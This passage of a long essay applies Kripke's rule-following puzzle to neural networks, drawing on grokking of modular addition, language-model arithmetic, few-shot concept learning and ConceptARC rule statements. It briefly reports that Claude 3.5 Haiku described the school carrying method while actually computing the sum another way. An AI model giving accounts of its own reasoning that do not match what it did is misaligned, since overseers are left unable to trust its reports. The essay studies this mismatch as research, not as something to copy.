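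Some researchers conclude that we should sometimes distrust simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution if evolution took millions of years to solve it and engineers have struggled with it for decades. If a simple network seems to solve such a problem, even on held-out data, it has probably found a shortcut. The paper proposes training a small network first and treating its success as a warning about the dataset. This seems sensible for object recognition, where we have independent reasons to think the task is hard. It would be bad advice for teaching a network to add, because addition is simpler than most of the rules that agree with it on small numbers.

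## Does a network trained on sums follow the rule of addition?

Kripke imagines a speaker who can consult every fact about herself. Nobody has such complete information about a real person, but researchers have it for some small neural networks. They know every training example, can read all the weights, and can sometimes check the network's answer to every sum it can accept as input.

### A clock with 113 hours

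Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. If a total reaches 113 or more, we subtract 113, so 68 + 57 comes to 12. Each number reaches the network as a separate symbol, and at the start of training the network has no information that 68 comes after 67.

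There are 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The number of functions that fit those training pairs has more than 18,000 digits.

The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands more passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Before the jump, the network computed a function that agreed with addition on every training pair but differed from it on most others, which made it a rival to addition like quus, though much messier.

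Nanda and colleagues examined the network throughout training and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorized the training pairs. It then gradually built up a general method while still relying on the memorized answers, and the jump came only when those answers faded away. They faded because of weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training. Grokking did not occur without such pressure towards small weights. The memorized answers and the general method both fitted the training pairs, so weight decay, rather than the data, determined which one the network ended up using. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) studies another possible source of bias on the same task, namely changes to a network's design that leave it less freedom to memorize.

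This differs somewhat from Kripke's case because the network never had to generalize from small numbers to larger ones. It only had to fill in gaps between its examples. A random 30% of all pairs includes about 2,850 sums in which at least one number is 57 or more, and nearly all of them contradict quus.

### How the network adds 68 and 57

The general method uses trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a dial, and does this at several frequencies. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to the number turns the hand by 14/113 of a full circle. The main network in the study relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

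For each frequency, the network computes the cosine and sine of the two angles, x and y, and combines them to get the cosine and sine of their total:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then compares this total with the angle of every possible answer. An answer's score at each frequency is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total, which is 1 if the two angles coincide and −1 if they are opposite. The network adds up each answer's scores across all the frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest sum. The table shows these steps for 68 + 57 and compares the right answer, 12, with a wrong one, 20. It weights the five frequencies equally, although the real network weights some more than others.

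| Frequency | Angle of 68 | Angle of 57 | Total | Score of 12 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 153° | 22° | 175° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 22° | 236° | 258° | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 242° | 245° | 127° | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 99° | 67° | 166° | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 105° | 83° | 188° | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Sum | | | | 5.00 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, eight steps turn the hand through 112/113 of a circle, so 12 and 20 end up in almost the same position, but the other frequencies separate them.

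To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they instead removed all the others, it did slightly better than the original network. A formula built only from the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

### Different methods, same answers

Other networks learn the same sums by another method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that take the point halfway between the two positions on the circle. This point's angle, measured from the center, is midway between the two original angles, so doubling it gives their total. For 68 and 57 at frequency 14, the midpoint is at 87.5°, which doubles to 175°, as before. The method works badly when the two positions are nearly opposite, because the midpoint is then close to the center and its direction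 is hard to read. The network compensates by using other frequencies, at which the same two numbers lie closer together.

Two networks can therefore give the same answers to all 12,769 sums by different methods. Similarly, one child counts on her fingers and another adds in columns, and we say that both mean addition. An unfamiliar method inside a network is not by itself a reason to think that it has learned an unfamiliar rule.

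It is also not obvious when two methods count as different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead to different mechanisms, but proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies them all.

A network's method may look disorderly only because of the vocabulary researchers use to describe it, just as whether "grue" or "green" looks contrived depends on one's vocabulary. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analyzed them with mathematics suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so we can multiply two of them by adding exponents: 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵. When the researchers described the networks in terms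 of exponents, they found a simple pattern in which the networks multiply by adding.

### Small sums in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and their methods are less tidy. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers 36 + 59. They built a substitute network that imitates the model but has more interpretable parts, and traced which parts influenced the answer.

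The researchers found two main paths in the model. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, and had in effect stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so together the two paths gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

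This mismatch makes the model's description poor evidence of how it will handle the next sum, but it does not show that the model meant something other than addition. A woman who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 may justify her answer by counting without lying about what she means by "plus". The two-path method could not work for long numbers without much extra machinery. An estimate within about five of the answer is good enough for 36 + 59, but for two twenty-digit numbers, an estimate that close would have to get almost every digit right, which is nearly as hard as doing the whole sum.

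Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of several open models in *Arithmetic without algorithms*. They found that a small share of the models' neurons did most of the computation, each applying a simple rule of thumb. A neuron might respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range and raise the scores of answers that are plausible for that range. Many neurons usually raise the score of the correct answer, and no single neuron determines it. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

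A skeptic might have imagined something close to a bag of heuristics. It gives the sum when enough of the heuristics apply, but nothing guarantees that they will also work together on numbers unlike those in training.

### Longer numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned open language models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on numbers up to four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The last row of the table shows a model that also received a marker for each digit's place in its number, so it could line up units with units and tens with tens.

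| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with place markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The fall is too steep to be explained by longer sums giving more chances to slip. If the Llama model had made mistakes at a steady rate per digit, it should still have got around 90% of the slightly longer sums right, instead of one in a thousand. Barman and colleagues conclude that such models have learned regularities tied to the range of their training data. They argue that if a system had learned the rule, limits of memory or precision would still make its performance decline, but gradually.

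The result with place markers complicates this conclusion. The markers contain no information about how to add or carry, yet they raised the score on the longest sums from zero to 34%, so much of the failure must have come from losing track of which digits belong together. A person can make the same mistake when adding two long numbers that aren't lined up, and we would not say that she had stopped meaning addition. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test combines two abilities, representing longer numbers and adding them.

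In another experiment, larger models received a written procedure for adding column by column, with a carry, and instructions to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. This looks much more like following the procedure with occasional errors. If the chance of getting five columns right is 90% and stays the same for each further five, the chance of getting 35 right is 0.9 to the power of 7, or 48%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero, whereas a constant error rate would have left it at about 25%.

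But Qwen3-32B often got sums right without following the procedure correctly. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. In the other 66, it either found the answer some other way or made mistakes in the steps that did not affect the result.

These are all open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. Many systems can also write and run a short program that adds numbers of almost any practical length. This is enough to get correct sums in practice, but it doesn't answer the skeptic, because Kripke's argument about the calculator also applies to the computer that runs the program.

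### Can looking inside answer the skeptic?

By checking all 12,769 pairs of numbers that the modulo 113 network accepts, we can rule out every rival function on those inputs. Examining the network's internal workings gives some further assurance that its answers will stay the same. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, imagine a model that has learned a concept on which 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it is 5. The small network could not have learned such a rule, or a date-dependent rule like grue, because it receives only two numbers and an equals sign, without a line number or a date.

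A language model receives all the text before the sum, so nobody can test the sum in every context. Understanding the mechanism would be more useful than more testing. If researchers could show that the parts that add last digits work the same way wherever the sum appears, they would have a reason to dismiss the 1389th line without testing it. Lindsey and colleagues found the same parts active in other settings that require adding, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number. This is encouraging, but it covers only the texts they examined.

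A model can also contain the right information and still give wrong answers. Barman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a given fact from a network's internal activity, to identify the last digit of the sum. In the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the probe was right 12.7% of the time, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Extra training that encouraged the model to represent numbers explicitly raised this to 84.8%. But the retrained model got only 27% of the slightly longer sums right, and almost none of those with three or four more digits.

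Even a complete account of a mechanism leaves open what its symbols stand for. Suppose one engineer uses a network to add modulo 113, and another uses the same network but takes its symbol for n to stand for 4ⁿ modulo 227. There are 113 such numbers, and multiplying two of them modulo 227 means adding their exponents modulo 113, so the network multiplies for the second engineer with exactly the same weights. Nothing inside the network makes one engineer right and the other wrong, since they differ only in how they use its inputs and outputs. This is a version of Kripke's question about "plus", and for a network with 113 arbitrary symbols, the answer has to come from outside the network.

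Whether an output counts as a mistake also depends on which function the network is supposed to compute. The formula built from five cosine scores left 5% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had a good reason to treat that 5% as noise, because using the formula alone reduced the loss on test pairs from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. But they measured that loss against addition. If somebody had wanted a slightly different function, part of the unexplained variation might have been signal. Similarly, we could describe the half-trained network, like the calculator with the worn contact, as adding badly or as computing some other function perfectly.

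Engineers can appeal to the function they intended the network to compute. But Kripke's skeptic will ask what made addition the function they intended, and they cannot answer that by examining the network.

### Following a rule or only conforming to one

Tanswell and Berg imagine a random number generator that happens to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The output conforms to the rule "add 2", but the machine was not following that rule or any other. A trained network, by contrast, gives sums because training favored weights that produce them. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough to count as following a rule.

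In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio argues that the network does not follow the rule, because it has no position in a shared practice. When an accountant states a total, she commits herself to it. Her colleagues may ask how she got it, she has to defend or withdraw it, and she bears the consequences if it is wrong. On this view, a language model only supplies outputs. People decide by their own standards whether an output is correct and whether it counts for anything at all, and they answer for what they do with it. Fenoglio argues that a more capable model would not change this. Nor would a model that could report accurately on its own internal states, because such a report is only an effect of those states until others can hold the model to it.

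Wittgenstein gives this view some support with a story that Lyre (2019) discusses in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*. A god creates an exact copy of part of England in the wilderness, and it lasts for two minutes. One of its inhabitants does exactly what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. Wittgenstein asks whether we ought to say that the man is calculating, and suggests that we might call the process something else if its past and future were different. Lyre thinks the man is not calculating. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not play Go, because it takes no part in the human practice of the game.

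The story shows at most that what happens in someone's head for two minutes does not determine whether he is calculating. A language model has a longer history. It learned from texts that people wrote while they were calculating, teaching and correcting each other, and for this reason Lyre says that translation programs have an indirect social grounding. Lyre also expects that a future system could become a real part of the language community. Fenoglio leaves open whether machines could acquire the necessary position if institutions changed. But if a new legal or professional arrangement could make a model a rule-follower without changing the model, the distinction concerns its standing among people and can't help us predict whether its next sum will be right.

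Tanswell and Berg assume that language models do not follow rules, and their argument is about trust. They say that no matter how reliable a model has been, it may have learned a concept that differs from ours in some case nobody has checked. Its record is strong evidence, like that from a probabilistic primality test, but not mathematical justification. Another mathematician might also have learned a deviant concept, but Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such deviations to be rare and easy to correct. They see a model as more like an alien intelligence, for which we have no comparable assurance.

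The results on longer numbers support Tanswell and Berg. A person who can reliably add fifteen-digit numbers doesn't fail on nearly every sum with sixteen or seventeen digits, so a model can fail where our experience with people would not lead us to look. But the assurance they find in human agreement also comes from experience, and people can gain experience with models. Much of the erratic behavior they describe comes from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which current models far surpass in mathematics. Researchers can also examine a model's mechanism in ways they cannot examine a colleague's, though so far this has given close to full assurance only for very small networks.

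Those more willing to say that networks follow rules can point to how people learn rules. Valeri (2025), in *'Bring Me an Apple!'*, stresses that for Wittgenstein learning ultimately rests on training by example, reward and punishment, not on explanation. A small child who learns to count cannot yet understand a definition of number. She repeats what adults do, they encourage or correct her, and after a while they say that she can count, without first having to find a rule inside her. Training a network by feedback looks similar, and if training can make the child able to follow rules, we need a reason why it could not do the same for the network.

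*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that learned by reinforcement to send each other signals and came to use a particular signal regularly for their own state, though nobody had given them a rule for this. The paper argues that the reward for the shared task serves as a practice, because it makes some uses of a signal succeed and others fail. It also says that whether the agents follow a rule or only conform to one depends on one's philosophical commitments. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) goes further and treats rules as models of consistencies observed in behavior. On that view, the same consistencies show whether an agent is using symbols meaningfully, so there is little difference between following a rule and conforming to one.

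Consistency cannot be enough, however. The schoolgirl who always forgets to carry is consistent, but she is still wrong to answer 115 for 68 + 57. Valeri also denies that training is enough. At some point the child begins to use what she has learned as a standard. She corrects her brother when he skips a number, notices her own slips, and objects if her teacher makes a mistake. The network that adds modulo 113 can do none of this. It produces an answer for any pair, but the only measure of its mistakes was a number that the engineers computed during training.

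Language models fall somewhere in between. They can check a sum, find an error, and tell a user that 68 + 57 is not 115. This is more trained behavior, as a defender of the practice view will say, but a child's checking also starts that way. A better objection is that correction affects children and models differently. Barman and colleagues observe that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments. If a pupil says that she carried the one and then writes 85 for 36 + 59, her teacher can point out the conflict, and she may take more care from then on. A language model will often correct itself too, but its weights don't change, so it may well make the same mistake in the next conversation.

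## Do language models find the rule that people intended from a few examples?

People often teach a language model a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. The model learns the task without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Ten examples in a prompt fit many more rules than millions of examples in a training set do, so the model's response depends heavily on its inductive bias. People also learn from a few examples, and psychologists have a mathematical account of how they narrow down the possible rules.

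### Three Dalmatians

Suppose a child hears an adult call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the adult then calls two more Dalmatians feps, all three meanings are still possible, but "Dalmatian" now seems much more likely. If "fep" meant dog, it would be a strange coincidence for all three dogs to be Dalmatians.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this by supposing that learners treat the examples as random draws from the things the word applies to. If a hypothesis covers N things, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/N. For n examples, all of which the hypothesis covers, this gives:

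P(examples | hypothesis) = (1/N)ⁿ

They call this the size principle, because it favors hypotheses that cover fewer things. Say there are 100 dogs in the child's world and 10 of them are Dalmatians. The chance that a particular Dalmatian is the example is 1/10 if "fep" means Dalmatian and 1/100 if it means dog, a ratio of 10 to 1. For three Dalmatians the probabilities are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, so the ratio is 1,000 to 1.

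The child combines this ratio with her prior using Bayes' rule. She might start out thinking a new word is 50 times more likely to mean "dog" than "Dalmatian", since people usually call a dog a dog. After one example of a Dalmatian, "dog" would still be 5 times more likely, but after three, "Dalmatian" would be 20 times more likely.

In the oatmeal example, every rule that fitted the data had the same likelihood because the learner was predicting each bowl's label and drew no conclusions from which bowls had turned up. The size principle treats the choice of examples as evidence. It still doesn't help with quus, because addition and quus each give one answer for every pair of numbers, so neither covers more cases than the other.

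A learner still needs a prior. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave every possible set of objects the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set that contains only the examples. A child who learned this way from three Dalmatians called "feps" would not call a fourth Dalmatian a fep.

For the pharmacy assistant, a bias toward simple rules favors "decline every question" over "decline questions about doses", but the size principle favors the narrower rule. If one customer question in twenty concerns a dose, each training conversation about a dose multiplies the odds in favor of the narrower rule by 20, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 10 trillion. This assumes that the staff drew the conversations at random from all those they wanted the assistant to decline. If they took them from a folder of complaints about doses, the learner can infer nothing from the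 absence of other topics.

### Children who knew more narrowed less

Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the size principle across varied datasets. Results with young children are less clear. Xu and Tenenbaum had reported that preschoolers, like adults, narrow a word's meaning after three matching examples. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, repeated the experiment with 41 children and also asked their parents which categories each child knew. The theory predicts that children who know more categories will narrow more, because a child has to distinguish Labradors from other dogs to notice that three Labradors would be a coincidence if the word meant any dog.

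Instead, only the children who knew fewer categories narrowed the new word's meaning when they saw more examples. After seeing one labeled toy, such as a Labrador, they extended the word to other members of the wider category, such as terriers, 26% of the time. After seeing three matching toys, they never did.

Jenkins and colleagues tested another 23 children with distinctive ribbons on two of the three toys, in case some children had mistaken them for a single toy. Those who knew fewer categories again narrowed the word's meaning, extending it 6% of the time. Those who knew more extended it 35% of the time, up from 25% after one toy, though this rise could easily be chance. Each group had only around ten children, but both samples showed the same pattern. Since adults do narrow, the tendency seems to weaken as children learn more categories and return later.

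Even in adults, the effect depends on the order of the examples. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 600 adults and found a large effect whenever people saw the single examples before the sets of three. The effect disappeared when the sets of three came first, because people then gave the narrow answer for single examples too. Lewis and Frank think people still had the earlier examples in mind and did not treat the single example as their only evidence.

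### The number game

Researchers have compared people and language models on the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that share an unknown property and judges which other numbers have it. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 255 sets of examples that people had already judged, and asked it about every number from 1 to 100.

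Given a single number such as 10, people accepted some nearby numbers and some related to it by a rule, such as other multiples of 5. The model mostly accepted only the number it was given. With three examples, it picked out rules in much the same way as people did.

Bazigaran and Sohn then fitted several versions of a Bayesian learner to the answers. People's answers best matched a learner that has a prior and averages over many hypotheses, while the model's best matched one that has no prior and picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. By the size principle, when the example is 10, that hypothesis is the set that contains only 10. The model therefore kept to the examples it was given, like the child who refuses to call a fourth Dalmatian a fep.

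More recent models err in the other direction, at least in one case. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, gave the examples 15, 39 and 35 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, ten times each. Every time, the model answered that 41 was likely to come from the same source, and gave as its reason that all the numbers were odd. Only two of the eleven people who judged this set agreed.

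The size principle may explain why people hesitate. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 13 from 15 to 39, so three examples favor the narrower range by (50/13)³, or about 57 to 1, before priors are taken into account. Wu and colleagues think people were hedging between odd numbers and numbers in the teens and thirties, while the models settled on the first compact rule that fitted. The team looked for cases where strong models disagree with a clear majority of people, so the example isn't typical, but it shows that a model can produce the simpler rule and still miss what most people would infer.

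### Labels that fit two rules

An early test of in-context learning used the same design as the experiments on question formation, but with prompts in place of training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts with 16 texts whose labels fitted two features equally well. In one case, every text labeled 1 was a positive movie review, and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then asked the model to label texts such as a positive restaurant review.

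Researchers tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Both had a strong tendency to label reviews by whether they were positive, not by topic, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to rely on superficial features, such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the feature that the dataset's creators intended. On comments that might be toxic, neither model clearly favored one feature.

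Users may want the models to follow the less usual feature, so Si and colleagues tried several ways of steering them toward it. The table shows the average share of answers that followed that feature.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
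| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples contradict the usual feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is the most surprising. Eight of the 16 examples now contradicted the usual rule, so a learner that discards rules that don't fit would have switched completely. On average, text-davinci-002 followed the right feature only about half the time. Some features may have been hard for it to detect, since it did much better with a text's genre than with its length. But explanations shifted it further toward the right feature than examples that ruled out the usual rule, which suggests to Si and colleagues that in-context learning partly consists of recognizing a familiar task.

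Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) later developed this idea in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. They treat a prompt as evidence about which task from pretraining produced it, and prove that under their assumptions the influence of rival tasks shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. The GPT-3 results show that 16 examples could be too few, at least for models of that time.

### Puzzles with an intended rule

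In Si's experiments, a user could have wanted either feature. Puzzle designers usually have one rule in mind, but a solver who finds a different rule may still give the right answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked models to state their rules as well as their answers.

They used ConceptARC, a simpler version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built ARC around notions he considered nearly innate in people, such as objects, number and basic geometry. He also assumed that a simple combination of these notions describes a puzzle better than a complex one. A puzzle therefore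 has one right answer only for solvers with a roughly human inductive bias.

ConceptARC has 480 puzzles on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Beger and colleagues gave them to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid either as an image or as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a color. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people who had seen the puzzles as images in an earlier study. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

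| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

On text, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude's score would rise to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format counted. The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three kinds. An intended rule captures what the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. The next table covers only puzzles that the solver got right. The models worked from text and could write and run Python. Using Python made little difference to o3's accuracy on text and slightly lowered that of the other two models.

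| Solver | Intended | Unintended but fitting | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Many people gave no usable rule, but 91.1% of the usable rules that people gave were ones the designers intended. So when o3 found the right grid, it was much more likely than a person to have used a rule the designers did not intend.

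In this setting o3 got 117 puzzles wrong, and for 52% of them it had stated an unintended rule that fitted every example. Like the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000, it continued correctly read examples in a different way than people intended.

### Sorting by color code

One puzzle shows several shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. A person in the earlier study stated this rule, and Claude gave an equivalent one. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the color's numerical code, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

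A simplified version shows how the two rules can give the same answers at first and then different ones. Suppose each grid has four shapes of equal size, so that only the color codes matter for Gemini's rule.

| Grid | Shapes from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | blue (1), magenta (6), cyan (8), green (3) | blue, green | blue, green |
| New grid | orange (7), red (2), gray (5), brown (9) | orange, brown | red, gray |

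In the example, the top and bottom shapes happen to have the two lowest codes. In the new grid they have the two highest, so Gemini's rule removes exactly the shapes that should stay.

The codes are arbitrary, and with a different numbering the same rule would remove different shapes. But Gemini received digits, not colors, and the order of digits is an obvious feature of that input. Like a speaker who grew up with "grue", it started from a vocabulary in which another rule looks natural. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, though nobody has tested this. They argue against inferring humanlike reasoning from a high score, and the result supports them. It is weaker evidence that people and models would differ given the same input.

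Models also found unintended rules that didn't involve color codes. In one puzzle, the solver should pick out the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works in the examples because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, but it would fail if a shape on top filled even less of its own rectangle. In other cases, o3 gave a separate rule for each example without finding what the examples had in common. People mostly described objects and shapes, while the models more often described cells, rows and values.

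### When the puzzle is an image

With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models find the intended rule. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place, so they could identify the rule for the top and bottom shapes and still draw the wrong grid.

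About 27% of the rules that fitted the examples were still unintended when models were given images, compared with 30% when they were given text. This suggests that the digits only partly explain the unintended rules, although a model with Python can convert an image into numbers and work from those.

### How much the stated rules show

Deciding whether a rule is the intended one takes judgment. When four members of the team independently sorted 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. That is good agreement for this kind of task, but it leaves some doubt about small differences between models.

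A more basic problem is that the rules are the models' own reports. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the accompanying grid in over 90% of cases, but a model can state a rule that matches its answer without having used that rule. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which gives its answer of 95, but it had used another method. The evidence is stronger when an unusual rule predicts a particular wrong grid and the model produces that grid, because few other methods would lead to the same mistake.

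The models also varied from one attempt to the next. Each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, and its rules for a given puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall proportion of rules in each category stayed steady, so the proportions reflect a tendency, but one attempt at a puzzle is weak evidence of how a model will treat that puzzle next time. The models date from 2025, and the researchers did not use the highest reasoning settings.

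### More puzzles and stronger models

A correct answer on one test grid can come from a rule that fails on another. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk with a program that generates puzzles. Its dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles on the same 16 concepts, and each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked by hand that the examples made each rule clear, and corrected the 6.2% of puzzles that were ambiguous or inconsistent. Three examples cannot exclude every rival rule, so "ambiguous" here must mean ambiguous to people.

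The tests covered only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right on average, with scores ranging from 33% on counting to 83% on finding the center. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If Qwen3.5-27B had either found the intended rule for a puzzle and applied it without error, or got every grid wrong, it would have got all ten grids right on about 63% of puzzles. If it had instead had the same independent chance of getting each grid right, it would have got all ten right on about 1%. The real figure was probably between these because the model had the intended rule for some puzzles and, for others, a rule that gives the same answer on only some grids. Errors in writing out a grid would also lower the figure, and it is impossible to tell the two causes apart from the scores alone.

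Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles formed clusters in the models' internal activity, mostly by operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, rather than by concept, such as "inside and outside". A human annotator identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles. The models may still have had the right rules, because a rule like "recolor whatever is inside the box" contains both an operation and a concept, and someone could reasonably file it under either. But the clusters show that a model can organize puzzles in a stable and sensible way that differs from the one their designers had in mind.

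The strongest systems have since scored much higher on ARC itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private test of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original benchmark, in results released on December 4. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments in which the system has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the organizers' standard setup. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special setup.

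These systems can find rules that work in unfamiliar settings. But their scores, like o3's 77.1%, measure success, not which rule produced it. Success in an interactive environment is better evidence that a system found the intended rule than success on a single grid, because a system that acts on a wrong rule will often see it fail and can try another. A model given a few examples in a prompt gets no such feedback unless the user checks the results.

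Wu and colleagues measured more generally how closely models match people's judgments. They ran 50 models through 258 psychology experiments and calculated how much of the variation in people's average answers each model accounted for. On experiments in text, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one group of people's answers predicted another's with a score of 0.93. Larger and newer models did better, but improvement was far slower than on mathematics and coding. Many of the experiments ask questions with no objectively right answer, such as who is most to blame for an accident, so a model can do very well on every test that has an answer key and still judge such cases differently from most people.

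## How widely does a fine-tuned model apply what it learned on one subject?

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model on 200 answers to economics questions, all of which favor free markets. The model might learn the rule "answer economics questions this way" or the rule "be the kind of speaker who answers this way". Both rules fit every example, because every example is about economics. If a customer asks about prisons or schools, a model that follows the first rule answers as it did before the training, while a model that follows the second answers as a free-market economist might. The bank probably intended the first rule, but none of its examples exclude the second.

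### Why a broad rule is available

A network that starts with random weights could hardly learn the second rule, because it has no information about kinds of speakers. A pretrained language model has a great deal of this information, because its training text comes from millions of people whose opinions and tastes tend to go together, and it can predict the rest of an article better if it infers what sort of person wrote the beginning.

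Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether models associate taste with politics. They took 200 answers to questions about music, half meant to sound left-wing and half right-wing, and 318 short answers on other subjects. Six models from different companies then classified each answer as left or right without seeing the researchers' labels. The models agreed with the labels in 92% of 3,107 judgments. This shows that models have learned a link between taste and politics that they can use, though it doesn't show that people would agree with the labels as often.

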